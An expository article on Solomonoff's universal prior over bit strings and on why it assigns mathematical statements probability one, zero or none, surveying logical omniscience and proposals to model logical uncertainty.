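# Solomonoff induction and the probability of mathematical statements

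## How Solomonoff's prior over bit strings is built

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It assigns a probability to the next bit of a sequence given the bits seen so far, starting from a prior that favours sequences which short computer programs can print. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, developed it in the early 1960s in response to an old problem about learning from experience. Bayesian reasoners update their probabilities on evidence, but the rules of probability don't determine which probabilities they should start with.

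Mathematical statements can also be uncertain. It is easy to check that 91 is composite, because 7 × 13 = 91, but nobody can run the computation needed to determine whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers, is consistent if it is sound, but its consistency can't be proved from those axioms. Solomonoff's prior is about as general as a prior can be, but it doesn't directly give probabilities for such statements, because it covers sequences of bits and a statement about numbers is not a set of bit sequences. Evaluating ways around this requires some knowledge of how the prior works and a little logic.

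### Sequences, events and measures

The basic object is an infinite sequence of bits, such as 010101… . An observer sees only a finite beginning of it, called a *string*. Each string x corresponds to the set of infinite sequences that begin with x. The empty string corresponds to the set of all sequences, and the set for x splits exactly into the set for x0 and the set for x1.

An *event* is a set of infinite bit sequences to which a measure can assign a probability. The simplest events each consist of all sequences that begin with a given finite string. Complements and countable unions of events are also events, so "there is a 1 somewhere" and "every even-numbered bit is 0" are events, as is any set containing exactly one infinite sequence.

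A *measure* μ gives every event a probability. We can define one by assigning a number μ(x) to each string x so that the empty string gets 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of n bits gets 2^(−n). Any single infinite sequence then has probability zero, since the probability of its first n bits approaches zero as n grows. At the other extreme, a measure can give 1 to every string of zeros and 0 to every other string, which makes the sequence 000… certain. Both measures are *computable*, meaning that a program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy.

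A measure also contains a rule for prediction. After the string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x).

### A machine fed with coin flips

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) produce it. He cautioned in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented." Leonid Levin later gave the rigorous version, defining the prior through machines that turn a stream of random bits into a stream of output. His definition appears in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin 2010), the translation of a dissertation he wrote under Andrei Kolmogorov in 1971.

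Such a device is now usually called a *monotone machine*. It reads its input and writes its output from left to right, using as much working memory as it needs. It can never erase a bit it has printed, so more input can only lengthen the output. It may print forever, or it may stop printing, either because it has halted or because it keeps computing without producing more output.

A *universal* monotone machine U can simulate every other monotone machine. One construction lists all monotone machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and gives each a binary codeword so that no codeword is the beginning of another. U reads a codeword, then runs the corresponding machine on the rest of the input.

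Now let a fair coin decide every input bit. The *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x. To write this as a sum, take all the finite inputs p that make U print x or an extension of x, and keep only the minimal ones, those that no longer suffice when they lose their last bit. The coin produces a given input of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), and two different minimal inputs can never both occur, so

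M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal inputs p for x.

Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, requires inputs to be minimal only to prevent double counting. If the input 0 already yields x, then so do 00 and 01, and their probability is already in the sum. A minimal input need not be the shortest one that yields x. Long, roundabout inputs also contribute, but very little. An input of 10 bits adds about a thousandth, and one of 20 bits about a millionth.

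### A worked example

A universal machine is too complicated to work through by hand, but a toy machine T with three rules illustrates most of the important ideas. If its input begins with 0, T prints 0s forever. If its input begins with 10, T prints 01 and stops. If its input begins with 11, T copies the rest of its input to the output. M_T(x) is the probability that T prints something beginning with x when its input is generated by coin flips.

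| String x | Minimal inputs | M_T(x) | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 110 | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 111 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 00 | 0, 1100 | 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 01 | 10, 1101 | 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 010 | 11010 | 0.03125 | 0.15625 |
| 011 | 11011 | 0.03125 | 0.15625 |

When the extended strings have at most two bits, the M_T values of a string's two one-bit extensions add up to the value of the string itself, as in M_T(00) + M_T(01) = 0.875 = M_T(0). This fails at three bits, where M_T(010) + M_T(011) is only 0.0625 but M_T(01) is 0.3125. The missing 0.25 is the probability that the coin produces the input 10, in which case the output ends after 01.

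A weighting that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. It gives the empty string at most 1, and gives x0 and x1 together at most as much as x, whereas a measure requires equality in both cases. The universal prior M is also a semimeasure. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that at every string x of length n, M loses at least a fraction c·2^(−K(n)) of its value, where c is a positive constant and K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. This happens because U can imitate a machine that runs any given program until it has printed n bits and then halts, so every program whose output begins with x has a counterpart that prints x and then halts.

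The losses are limited on typical data. In a 2008 paper, whose abstract appears in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff considered the chance at each step that the machine never prints another bit. The expected sum of these chances over the whole sequence is at most k ln 2, where k is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source that generates the data.

### Normalisation

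Someone who knows that the data will continue has no use for probability on sequences that end. Solomonoff's remedy is to rescale at every step, so that the two possible next bits share all the probability between them. The *normalised prior* M_norm gives the empty string 1, and after that

M_norm(x1) = M_norm(x) · M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

with the corresponding formula for x0. In the toy example, the unnormalised predictions after 01 are 0.1 for a 0 and 0.1 for a 1, and the remaining 0.8 sits on the possibility that nothing follows. Normalisation turns them into 0.5 and 0.5. The ratio between the two bits stays the same, M_norm is a true measure, and no string has a smaller value under M_norm than under M.

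Oddly, this remedy gives the quarter that belonged to the input 10 to strings that this input never prints, and 010 ends up with five times its former weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also examine a different repair, which discards every input whose output ends and rescales what is left. For the toy machine, the remaining inputs have a total weight of 0.75, so after rescaling the string 01 gets 1/12 (about 0.083), compared with 0.3125 under Solomonoff's method. The choice of repair can therefore change the probabilities a good deal. For most theorems it makes no difference whether one uses M or M_norm, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found patterns that M_norm learns and M can miss.

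### The prior as a mixture, and dominance

There is a second way to look at M. Every input that makes U print anything consists of a codeword for some machine T_i followed by an input for that machine. Grouping the sum by codeword gives

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where ν_i(x) is the probability that T_i, fed with coin flips, prints something beginning with x, and the weight w_i is 2 to the minus the length of its codeword. Because no codeword begins another, the weights add up to at most one.

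The toy machine has this form. It puts weight 1/2 on "all zeros", 1/4 on "01 and then nothing" and 1/4 on "fair coin". For the string 00 this gives 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 0.5625, as before. Prediction is then ordinary Bayesian updating. After 00, "01 and then nothing" has probability 0, "all zeros" has risen to 0.5/0.5625, or about 89%, and "fair coin" has the remaining 11%.

For a universal machine, the list of hypotheses contains every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, including every computable measure. Earlier authors knew that the random-program definition and the mixture definition agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues show that the two definitions give exactly the same class of priors, leaving aside the empty string, so one may use whichever is more convenient.

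The mixture form makes the most important property of M obvious. All the terms are non-negative, so dropping every term except one can only reduce the sum:

M(x) ≥ w_i · ν_i(x) for every string x.

This property, called *dominance*, means that M(x) is never smaller than a fixed positive fraction of ν_i(x), however long x becomes. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the fraction as 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for ν_i. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe can therefore assign any string at most about a million times the probability that M assigns it.

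A machine that can print every string does not necessarily give each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other machine gives it. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives the example of a machine that only copies its input. It can print any string, but it gives a string of n zeros a probability of only 2^(−n), while a machine that always prints zeros gives that string a probability of 1. As n grows, 2^(−n) falls below any fixed fraction of 1. The toy machine fails in the same way on strings of ones.

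Dominance also implies that if a program prints an infinite sequence, the value of M on the sequence's beginnings never falls below some positive number. Levin also derives the converse, that some program prints the sequence if these values stay above a positive number. This was already known for machines with random inputs. The converse holds because at most 2^k strings of any one length can have a value of 2^(−k) or more, so a program given a finite amount of extra information can follow the right branch among them.

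He also estimates that the probability M assigns to a 1 after n zeros is typically around 1/n, because specifying where the run ends takes about log₂ n bits. Levin warns against using this figure carelessly. After 10,000 years of daily sunrises, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow would be about 1 in 3,650,000 only if nobody knew anything else about the sun.

The values of M depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching from one machine to another changes them by at most a constant factor, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given string, two machines can be chosen to make the ratio between their values as large as one likes. Young points out that a poor choice of machine can make the guaranteed error bounds arbitrarily large.

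### The convergence theorem

If the bits come from a source with a computable measure μ that the predictor does not know, the error at each step is the difference between the probabilities that M_norm and μ give to a 1. Solomonoff, citing his 1978 paper, states that the expected sum of the squared errors is less than −½ ln c, where c is the dominance constant for M_norm and μ. This bound is roughly 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe μ. For a source with a 100-bit description, it is about 35, even if the data never end. Because the total is finite, the individual errors must tend to zero. The predictions of the unnormalised M also converge to those of μ, with μ-probability one, according to a theorem that Lattimore and colleagues state.

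The proof is short when the source is a program that prints one definite sequence, such as the binary digits of π. The source gives probability 1 to each beginning of the sequence, so by dominance M gives the first n digits a value of at least c, for every n. This value is the product of the probabilities M gave to each of the n digits in turn. If infinitely many of these factors were 0.9 or less, the product would eventually fall below c, so only finitely many can be. The same holds for any other number below one. If c is 2^(−k), M gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most k times. On the sequence 000…, the toy machine's successive predictions for a 0 are 0.875, 0.643, 0.944 and 0.971, and their product never falls below 0.5.

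For a random source, the expected logarithm of the ratio of μ to M_norm is below −ln c, by dominance. This expectation is a sum with one term for each bit. Each term is at least twice the squared difference in the predictions, which gives the factor ½.

The theorem assumes only that μ is computable, so it gives no guarantee if no computable source generates the data. The proof uses only one property of the prior, dominance. Sterkenburg argues from this that the preference for short programs, which many authors regard as a vindication of Occam's razor, plays no independent role in making the predictions reliable.

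### How far a program can get

A program can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever it finds another minimal input p that prints x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). Functions that a program can approximate this way are called *lower semicomputable*. We can't tell how close the total is to M(x), because an input that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print x on the next one. The exact values of M thus depend on which programs ever finish.

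No program can compute M to a known accuracy. Leike and Hutter show this by contradiction. If M were computable, a program could print a sequence by writing 0 whenever M gives the next bit a probability above one half of being 1, and writing 1 otherwise. M would then give each bit a probability of at most one half, so it would give the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), which goes to zero as n grows. But because a program prints the sequence, dominance keeps that probability above a positive constant for every n.

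The same argument explains why the theory uses semimeasures. Mixing only the computable measures would be simpler, but such a mixture dominates all of them and therefore cannot itself be computable. The larger class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains its own mixture. Sterkenburg regards the lost probability as mainly a formal concession made to get this property, and doubts that it has a natural interpretation.

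The prediction M(x1)/M(x) is harder to approximate than M itself because it is a ratio of two numbers that a program can only approach from below. The estimated ratio can rise as the estimate of M(x1) increases and fall as the estimate of M(x) increases. It still converges to the true ratio, which makes the prediction *limit-computable*.

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose there were such a program. Whenever M's prediction for a 1 exceeds one half, the program would confirm this after finitely many steps. A second program could then use it to search through the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, in parallel, until it confirms a prediction above one half for yet another 1. The search must succeed, because a program prints 111… and M's predictions converge on it. The second program prints the string it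 found, followed by a 0. It then continues with 1s until it again confirms a prediction above one half, prints another 0, and repeats this forever. Since a program prints this infinite sequence, M's predictions should converge to the correct bits. But this contradicts the construction, in which M's prediction for a 1 exceeds one half just before each of the infinitely many 0s.

For M_norm, both the values and the predictions are limit-computable, but not computable in any stronger sense. The alternative repair discards all inputs whose output ends, and Leike and Hutter give a universal machine for which the resulting weighting is not even limit-computable.

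Anyone who wants to use M in practice must stop approximating it at some point and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg observes that if the stopping rule is computable, the whole method is too, and it loses the universal guarantee that makes M attractive.

### Sentences, proofs and completions

A *sentence* of arithmetic is a formula built from 0, "plus one", addition, multiplication, equality, the logical words "not", "and", "or" and "if", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". One of these two phrases introduces each variable in the sentence, so the sentence is either true or false of the natural numbers.

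*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, consists of axioms for "plus one", addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction for every property that a formula can express. A *proof* in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Its last line is a *theorem*. A program can check whether a list is a proof, so by going through all finite lists, shortest first, it can eventually print every theorem of PA. As with the approximation of M from below, the process is one-sided, because a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear.

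Sentences are finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can number them by sorting them by length and then alphabetically. A program can translate between a sentence and its number. Kurt Gödel numbered proofs as well, which let him turn claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For example, "PA is consistent" becomes "no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1".

A sentence is *undecidable* in PA if PA proves neither it nor its negation. By Gödel's 1931 theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, PA has undecidable sentences if it is consistent, and so does every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list.

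A *completion of PA* is a consistent theory that contains PA and decides every sentence of arithmetic. Completions exist if PA is consistent. Going through the sentences in order, and adding each one if it is consistent with PA and everything added so far or its negation if it is not, produces a completion. No program can carry out this construction, because no program can decide consistency at each step. No program can print a completion by another method either, because it would be listing the axioms of a consistent extension of PA with no undecidable sentences, which the theorem of Gödel and Rosser rules out. There are uncountably many completions. If PA is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, one of them is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic.

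The statement that 91 is composite becomes the sentence "there are numbers a and b, both greater than 1, with a × b = 91". PA proves it in a few lines from 7 × 13 = 91, so it belongs to every completion of PA.

The statement that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7 takes more work to express, since π is not a natural number. One way is to write a program that computes the digits of π and encode the program's run in arithmetic. The run is finite and its record can serve as a proof, so PA proves either this sentence or its negation, and all completions of PA agree on it. Nobody knows which one PA proves. Writing out all the digits up to that position would take more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most people asked to bet on the statement would give it a probability of one in ten.

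The consistency of PA is different, because no amount of computing would settle it. If PA is sound, it does not prove 0 = 1, so the sentence expressing its consistency is true. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this sentence unless PA is inconsistent. A sound PA also cannot prove the negation, because the negation is false. Some completions of PA therefore contain the sentence, and others contain its negation.

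## Why a theorem gets probability one or no probability at all

### Is the statement an event?

A prior over bit sequences gives probabilities only to events, which are sets of sequences, so a statement has a probability only if it corresponds to such a set. After the string x, "the next bit is 1" corresponds to the sequences that begin with x1, and its probability is M_norm(x1)/M_norm(x). "The first million bits contain more 1s than 0s" also describes an event, because each sequence either fits it or doesn't.

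The statement "91 is composite" isn't about sequences, so M_norm assigns it no probability, just as a model of dice rolls assigns none to rain tomorrow. This is different from assigning it probability zero. A fair-coin measure has the same gap, so the gap doesn't come from short programs or the choice of universal machine.

We can give a mathematical statement a probability by treating it as the set of sequences in which it holds. The statement "7 × 13 = 91" holds whatever the bits are, so its set contains every sequence and M_norm gives it probability one. "91 is prime" holds in no sequence, so its set is empty and gets zero. The statement that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7 also gets either one or zero, but nobody knows which. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" gets one if it is true, even though PA can't prove it. The method only turns truth values into numbers, so it doesn't help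 anyone who doesn't already know whether the statement is true.

The value of one holds for M_norm but not for M, which gives some probability to outputs that stop. These outputs belong to no set of infinite sequences. The toy machine from the previous section prints an infinite sequence with probability 0.75, so its unnormalised weights would give "91 is composite" 0.75 and "91 is prime" 0. Every other true statement would also get 0.75, because the missing 0.25 is the probability that the output stops and has nothing to do with 91.

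### Why certainty spreads to every consequence

Another option is to forget about bit sequences and give probabilities directly to sentences. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls such an assignment P *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

1. A tautology gets probability 1.
2. Logically equivalent sentences get the same probability.
3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any sentences A and B.

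Now suppose that A entails B, so that B must be true if A is. Applying the third condition to B gives

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A).

Because A entails B, the sentence "B and A" is equivalent to A, so by the second condition the two have the same probability. The last term can't be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A). In particular, if A has probability one, so does B.

This covers all the theorems of PA. PA has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many. If each of those has probability one, so does their conjunction, because the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, which is zero. The conjunction entails the theorem, so the theorem has probability one too. Anyone who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem, whether or not anyone has found its proof. This property is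 known as *logical omniscience*.

Most people find this hard to accept as a standard for human beings. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) asks whether it was irrational to be less confident of Fermat's last theorem than of the Peano axioms before anyone had proved the theorem. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of it contained an error. The same standard requires that the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma, which are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory, had the same probability before anyone knew they were equivalent.

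Coherence still allows doubt about a sentence that no computation could settle, but not about a digit of π that a long enough computation would settle. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to Haim Gaifman, about coherent assignments that give every theorem of PA probability one. They are exactly the assignments we can get by choosing a model of PA (a structure in which all the axioms hold) at random and giving each sentence the probability that it is true in that model. The sentences true in a given model form a completion of PA, so we can also think of this as choosing a completion at random. All completions agree about the digit of π but, if PA is sound, they don't all agree about the consistency of PA, so the consistency statement can have any probability from zero to one.

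### Giving the digit of π a probability of 0.1

Someone who is certain of the axioms of PA might give each of the ten possible values of the digit a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are incoherent, although they add up to one and look reasonable, because PA proves one of the ten statements and refutes the other nine. A coherent person would give the proved statement a probability of 1 and the others 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, consider the case in which the digit is 8. "The digit is not 7" must then have a probability of 1, though most people would say 0.9.

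Philosophers often use bets to explain what is wrong with incoherence. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) states the usual assumption that a person with probability p for a statement should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the statement is true. Our person will pay 89 cents for a ticket on "the digit is not 8". If the digit is 8, that ticket can't pay out in any logically possible situation, so the person is certain to lose 89 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

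But to choose this particular ticket to sell, a bookmaker would have to know that the digit is 8. A bookmaker who also can't do the computation can't tell which of the ten "the digit is not …" tickets is worthless, and so can't exploit the sure loss even though it exists.

The probability of 0.1 also seems reasonable. Yuan gives a similar example, in which someone wonders whether a large number N is prime but hasn't tried dividing it by anything. The prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, suggests estimating the probability that N is prime as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For 91 this gives about 0.22. Someone who knew only the rough size of 91 might therefore give "91 is composite" a probability of 0.78 and raise it to 1 after finding that 7 divides it, but a coherent person would have given it probability 1 from the start.

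Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which no amount of thinking can resolve. But someone who thought about the digit for long enough could rightly move from 10% to nearly 0% or 100% without observing anything new. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts is called *logical uncertainty*.

### Boolean or deductive omniscience

What the axioms of probability require depends on what counts as entailment. *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the axioms require certainty only about Boolean tautologies, which are sentences that are true because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine their parts, such as "the next ball will be white or it will not be white". People can calculate poker odds without having any opinion about Fermat's last theorem.

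The post extends this to a far richer language, with atomic sentences such as "there is an elephant between these two points one second after the universe starts". A table can list every way of making the atomic sentences true or false, one per row, with row probabilities that add up to one. A Boolean tautology is true in every row, so it gets a probability of one. Fermat's last theorem is not a combination of these atomic sentences, so the table gives it no probability.

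One commenter replied that a language that can't express the theorem gives it no probability at all, rather than a probability below one. The author agreed, and thought this supported the original point. The commenter also suggested that arithmetic could enter through ordinary objects, for example as the probability that there are two elephants given that there is one on the left and one on the right. The author answered that this is a claim about elephants, not the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. Another commenter pointed out that the exact Solomonoff prior depends on whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem ever finds one. The author found this convincing, but still doubted that it gives the theorem itself a probability.

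I think the dispute largely goes away once we specify the language.

For example, suppose we treat "7 × 13 = 91" and "91 is composite" as two atomic sentences. The Boolean rules then allow a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because they ignore what the sentences mean and so miss the connection between them. In a language that can express multiplication and "there is a number", the first sentence entails the second, and anyone certain of the axioms must give both a probability of one.

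Even Boolean omniscience is a demanding requirement. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student checking Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The law is a Boolean tautology with only four rows in its truth table, but the student is surely not irrational to have doubts before filling them in. A truth table for 300 atomic sentences has about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

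The commenters also disagreed about what should happen when someone proves a theorem. One argued that Bayesians may not change their probabilities without new evidence, so a theorem with a probability below one becomes a problem once someone deduces it from certainties. Another asked why the deduction can't be the evidence. Someone who starts with even odds that 4 is prime could lower them after observing that they have found a factor. The evidence would then be "I have found a factor", which is a statement about a person doing arithmetic and differs from the statement that 4 has a factor.

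### Predicting what a calculator will print

"This calculator will print 7" is also a statement about an event in the world. If the bit sequence is a record of the calculator's display, the statement corresponds to the set of sequences with the code for 7 in the right place. M_norm gives this event an ordinary probability, which depends on what the calculator has printed so far.

Some defenders of Solomonoff induction have argued that a Solomonoff predictor could reason about a theorem as people do, using a mental model of the mathematical objects. For example, it might add three and five by picturing apples and counting them. On this view, it could give a theorem a probability of 50%, just as it could give rain 50%, without first working out which programs halt.

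But the probability of a printout is often a poor substitute for the probability of a statement. If a calculator gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, the probability that it will output "composite" for 91 is 0.99, however certain we are that 91 is composite. No calculator will ever reach the 10^100th digit of π, so for each of the ten possible values, the probability that a calculator will correctly compute and print it should be almost zero. Yet one of the ten statements about the digit is true. If PA is consistent, a machine that searches its theorems for 0 = 1 can only ever report that it hasn't found a contradiction yet.

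The proposal also fails when the calculator is reliable and the questions are feasible. If the calculator prints the digits of π in order, M_norm's probability for the correct next digit approaches one, by the convergence theorem. It doesn't stay near 0.1, because M includes the full output of every program, however long the program takes. Any remaining uncertainty is about which program describes the calculator, not about π. A practical approximation that cuts off long computations might well assign probability 0.1 to a distant digit, but the convergence theorem doesn't justify trusting that number.

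One can also replace a mathematical statement with one about words. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* describes someone in a T-shirt who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, and the person is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, someone who doubts that a dodecahedron has 12 faces may not know what the word means. People could have used these words differently, so doubts about their meaning fit easily into ordinary probability theory.

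Schwarz doesn't think this works for the hard cases. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is divisible by 3. She already knew everything he told her, including what the words meant. In his view, she had all the information she needed but hadn't put it together.

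### Tying the axioms to what someone has proved

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the same difficulty in 1967, using the example of a remote digit of π. To follow the theory fully, a person who had to bet on the digit would need to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

One response is to accept logical omniscience as an ideal that people can only approach. Dogramaci objects that a perfectly rational person need not have unlimited memory or speed, and that nobody has a duty to work out every consequence of their beliefs, most of which are uninteresting. Pettigrew accepts the requirement for ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage. Solomonoff's predictor is an agent of this kind, so logical omniscience is a reasonable requirement for it. But other agents can't use the ideal to decide how confident to be in a statement before they have a proof.

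I. J. Good (1950) and Ian Hacking (1967) instead looked for ways to weaken the theory. On Hacking's proposal, as Dogramaci summarises it, people must be certain of a logical truth only when they know it is one. They must add the probabilities of two alternatives to get the probability of "one or the other" only when they know the alternatives exclude each other.

Pettigrew develops this into a fuller theory. He calls a world *personally possible* for someone if they haven't yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Such a world may be logically impossible, since it only has to make each statement the person has a view on either true or false. Hacking's idea was that a set of bets should count against a person's rationality only if it loses money in every personally possible world. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, people avoid such bets exactly when their probabilities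 are a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

Pettigrew illustrates this with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". To apply his example to π, let A be "the digit is 7", B "the digit is 8" and C "the digit is 7 or 8".

| What the person has worked out | Open combinations for A, B, C | Permitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | All eight | Any |
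| C means "A or B" | TTT, TFT, FTT, FFF | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| A and B also can't both be true | TFT, FTT, FFF | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

Someone who gives A and B a probability of 0.1 each may begin by giving C only 0.05, but must raise it to at least 0.1 in the second row and to exactly 0.2 in the third. They don't have to compute the digit. If they did and found an 8, only FTT would remain, and the probabilities of A, B and C would have to be 0, 1 and 1.

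Dogramaci objects that a related theory requires nothing of anyone, because any proposition might be false in some world that somebody considers possible. Pettigrew replies that this would show only that there is no proposition everyone must be certain of. Each person may still have to be certain of particular things. For example, Pettigrew has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world in which the implication fails, and it would be irrational for him to doubt it.

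Pettigrew's reply seems right, but the theory remains very permissive in the most important case, before the person has ruled anything out. A probability of 0.999 that the digit is 7 is then as acceptable as 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of all proposals that relax the axioms until someone finds a proof. Such proposals allow uncertainty about theorems without specifying which probabilities are reasonable.

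Schwarz instead objects that it is unclear what the impossible worlds are like. Suppose a chess player makes a move without noticing that it allows checkmate in two. If the player gave some probability to a world in which the move was safe, no explanation of what prevents the checkmate in that world seems plausible. It can't be that the opponent's bishop is unable to move, for example, since the player knew how bishops move. Similarly, it is unclear at which step the calculation of π goes differently in a world where the digit is 7 instead of 8. Pettigrew's mathematics works without these details because it uses only the truth values, but for the same reason it doesn't explain how the player failed to see the checkmate.

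### Treating an entailment as an unanalysed sentence

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, came to the problem through the history of science. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If this evidence e was already certain, updating on it could not change the probability of the hypothesis h. Garber answers that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that h entails e. A logically omniscient person could not make this discovery, because they would have known about the entailment from the start.

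One remedy is to let people repair their probabilities after each discovery. When they learn that A entails B, they raise the probability of B given A to one and make whatever other changes coherence requires. Garber objects that this rule doesn't determine the new probabilities. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.5 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.3. The two must become equal, but people could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.5, or raise both to 0.8. The rule also doesn't help in Einstein's case, because if e is already certain, its probability given h is already one.

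Garber instead proposes a small language for the problem at hand, in which "A entails B" is an atomic sentence with no internal structure. Coherence then places no limits on its probability, just as it places none on "the next ball is white". To give the sentence some of its intended meaning, Garber adds one condition:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Garber requires that if A is true and A entails B, then B is true as well. He proves that, even with this condition, every entailment sentence can have a probability strictly between zero and one, except those stating that a tautology entails a contradiction.

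In Garber's numerical example, e is certain, and the other probabilities are as follows:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4. After someone discovers the entailment, only the first column remains, and the probability rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with a logical discovery as the evidence.

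The same method works for π. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms that the calculation needs, and suppose that "A entails that the digit is 7" has a probability of 0.1. If someone who is certain of A learns that this entailment holds, their probability that the digit is 7 becomes one. The method also separates truth from provability, because a person can be nearly certain that PA is consistent while giving almost no probability to "the axioms of PA entail that PA is consistent".

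Garber's theorem shows only that learning an entailment can raise the probability of a hypothesis. If we swap the two entries in the top row of the table and change the bottom row to 0.3 and 0.3, the initial probabilities of h and of the entailment stay at 0.4, and Garber's condition still holds. But learning the entailment now lowers the probability of h to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Garber leaves it to historians to check whether scientists such as Einstein had probabilities of the right kind. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like this can't solve the problem of old evidence, and that the standard Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution.

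Pettigrew also points out that someone might have a view on h, e and "h entails e" without realising how the third sentence relates to the other two. To learn what "h entails e" means, they would have to rule out only the world in which h and "h entails e" are true but e is false. Learning that one of the three sentences is true wouldn't do this, because none of them is false in that world alone. Pettigrew therefore allows people to rule out worlds directly as well as by learning sentences.

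Garber's language also keeps some of the omniscience it was meant to remove, because its Boolean tautologies must still have a probability of one. His condition captures only a small part of what "entails" means. It allows someone to be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, but to give "A entails C" a probability of only 0.5. We could add a rule to forbid this, and similar rules for every other simple step of logic. But as Dogramaci notes, simple steps are enough to reach every consequence in first-order logic, the logic in which PA is written. If people had to be certain of every such step and every chain of steps, they would be logically omniscient again. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, find the same tension in the wider literature, where some proposals replace logical omniscience with another idealisation and others give up too much logic.

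## How mathematical facts fix the values of the prior

The universal prior M does not assign probabilities to theorems, but its values depend on which mathematical statements are true. M(x) is the sum of the weights of all inputs that make the universal machine print x, and whether an input does so can depend on any fact that a computation could establish.

### A program that searches before it prints

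The standard example, from the comments on *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. It goes through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all exponents n above 2, looking for a case in which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If it finds one, it prints X, the data observed so far. Otherwise it searches forever and prints nothing.

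Fermat's last theorem states that there is no such case. Because the theorem is true, the program adds nothing to M(X). If the theorem were false, the program would add 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. Anyone who wants the exact value of M(X) therefore has to know whether the theorem is true.

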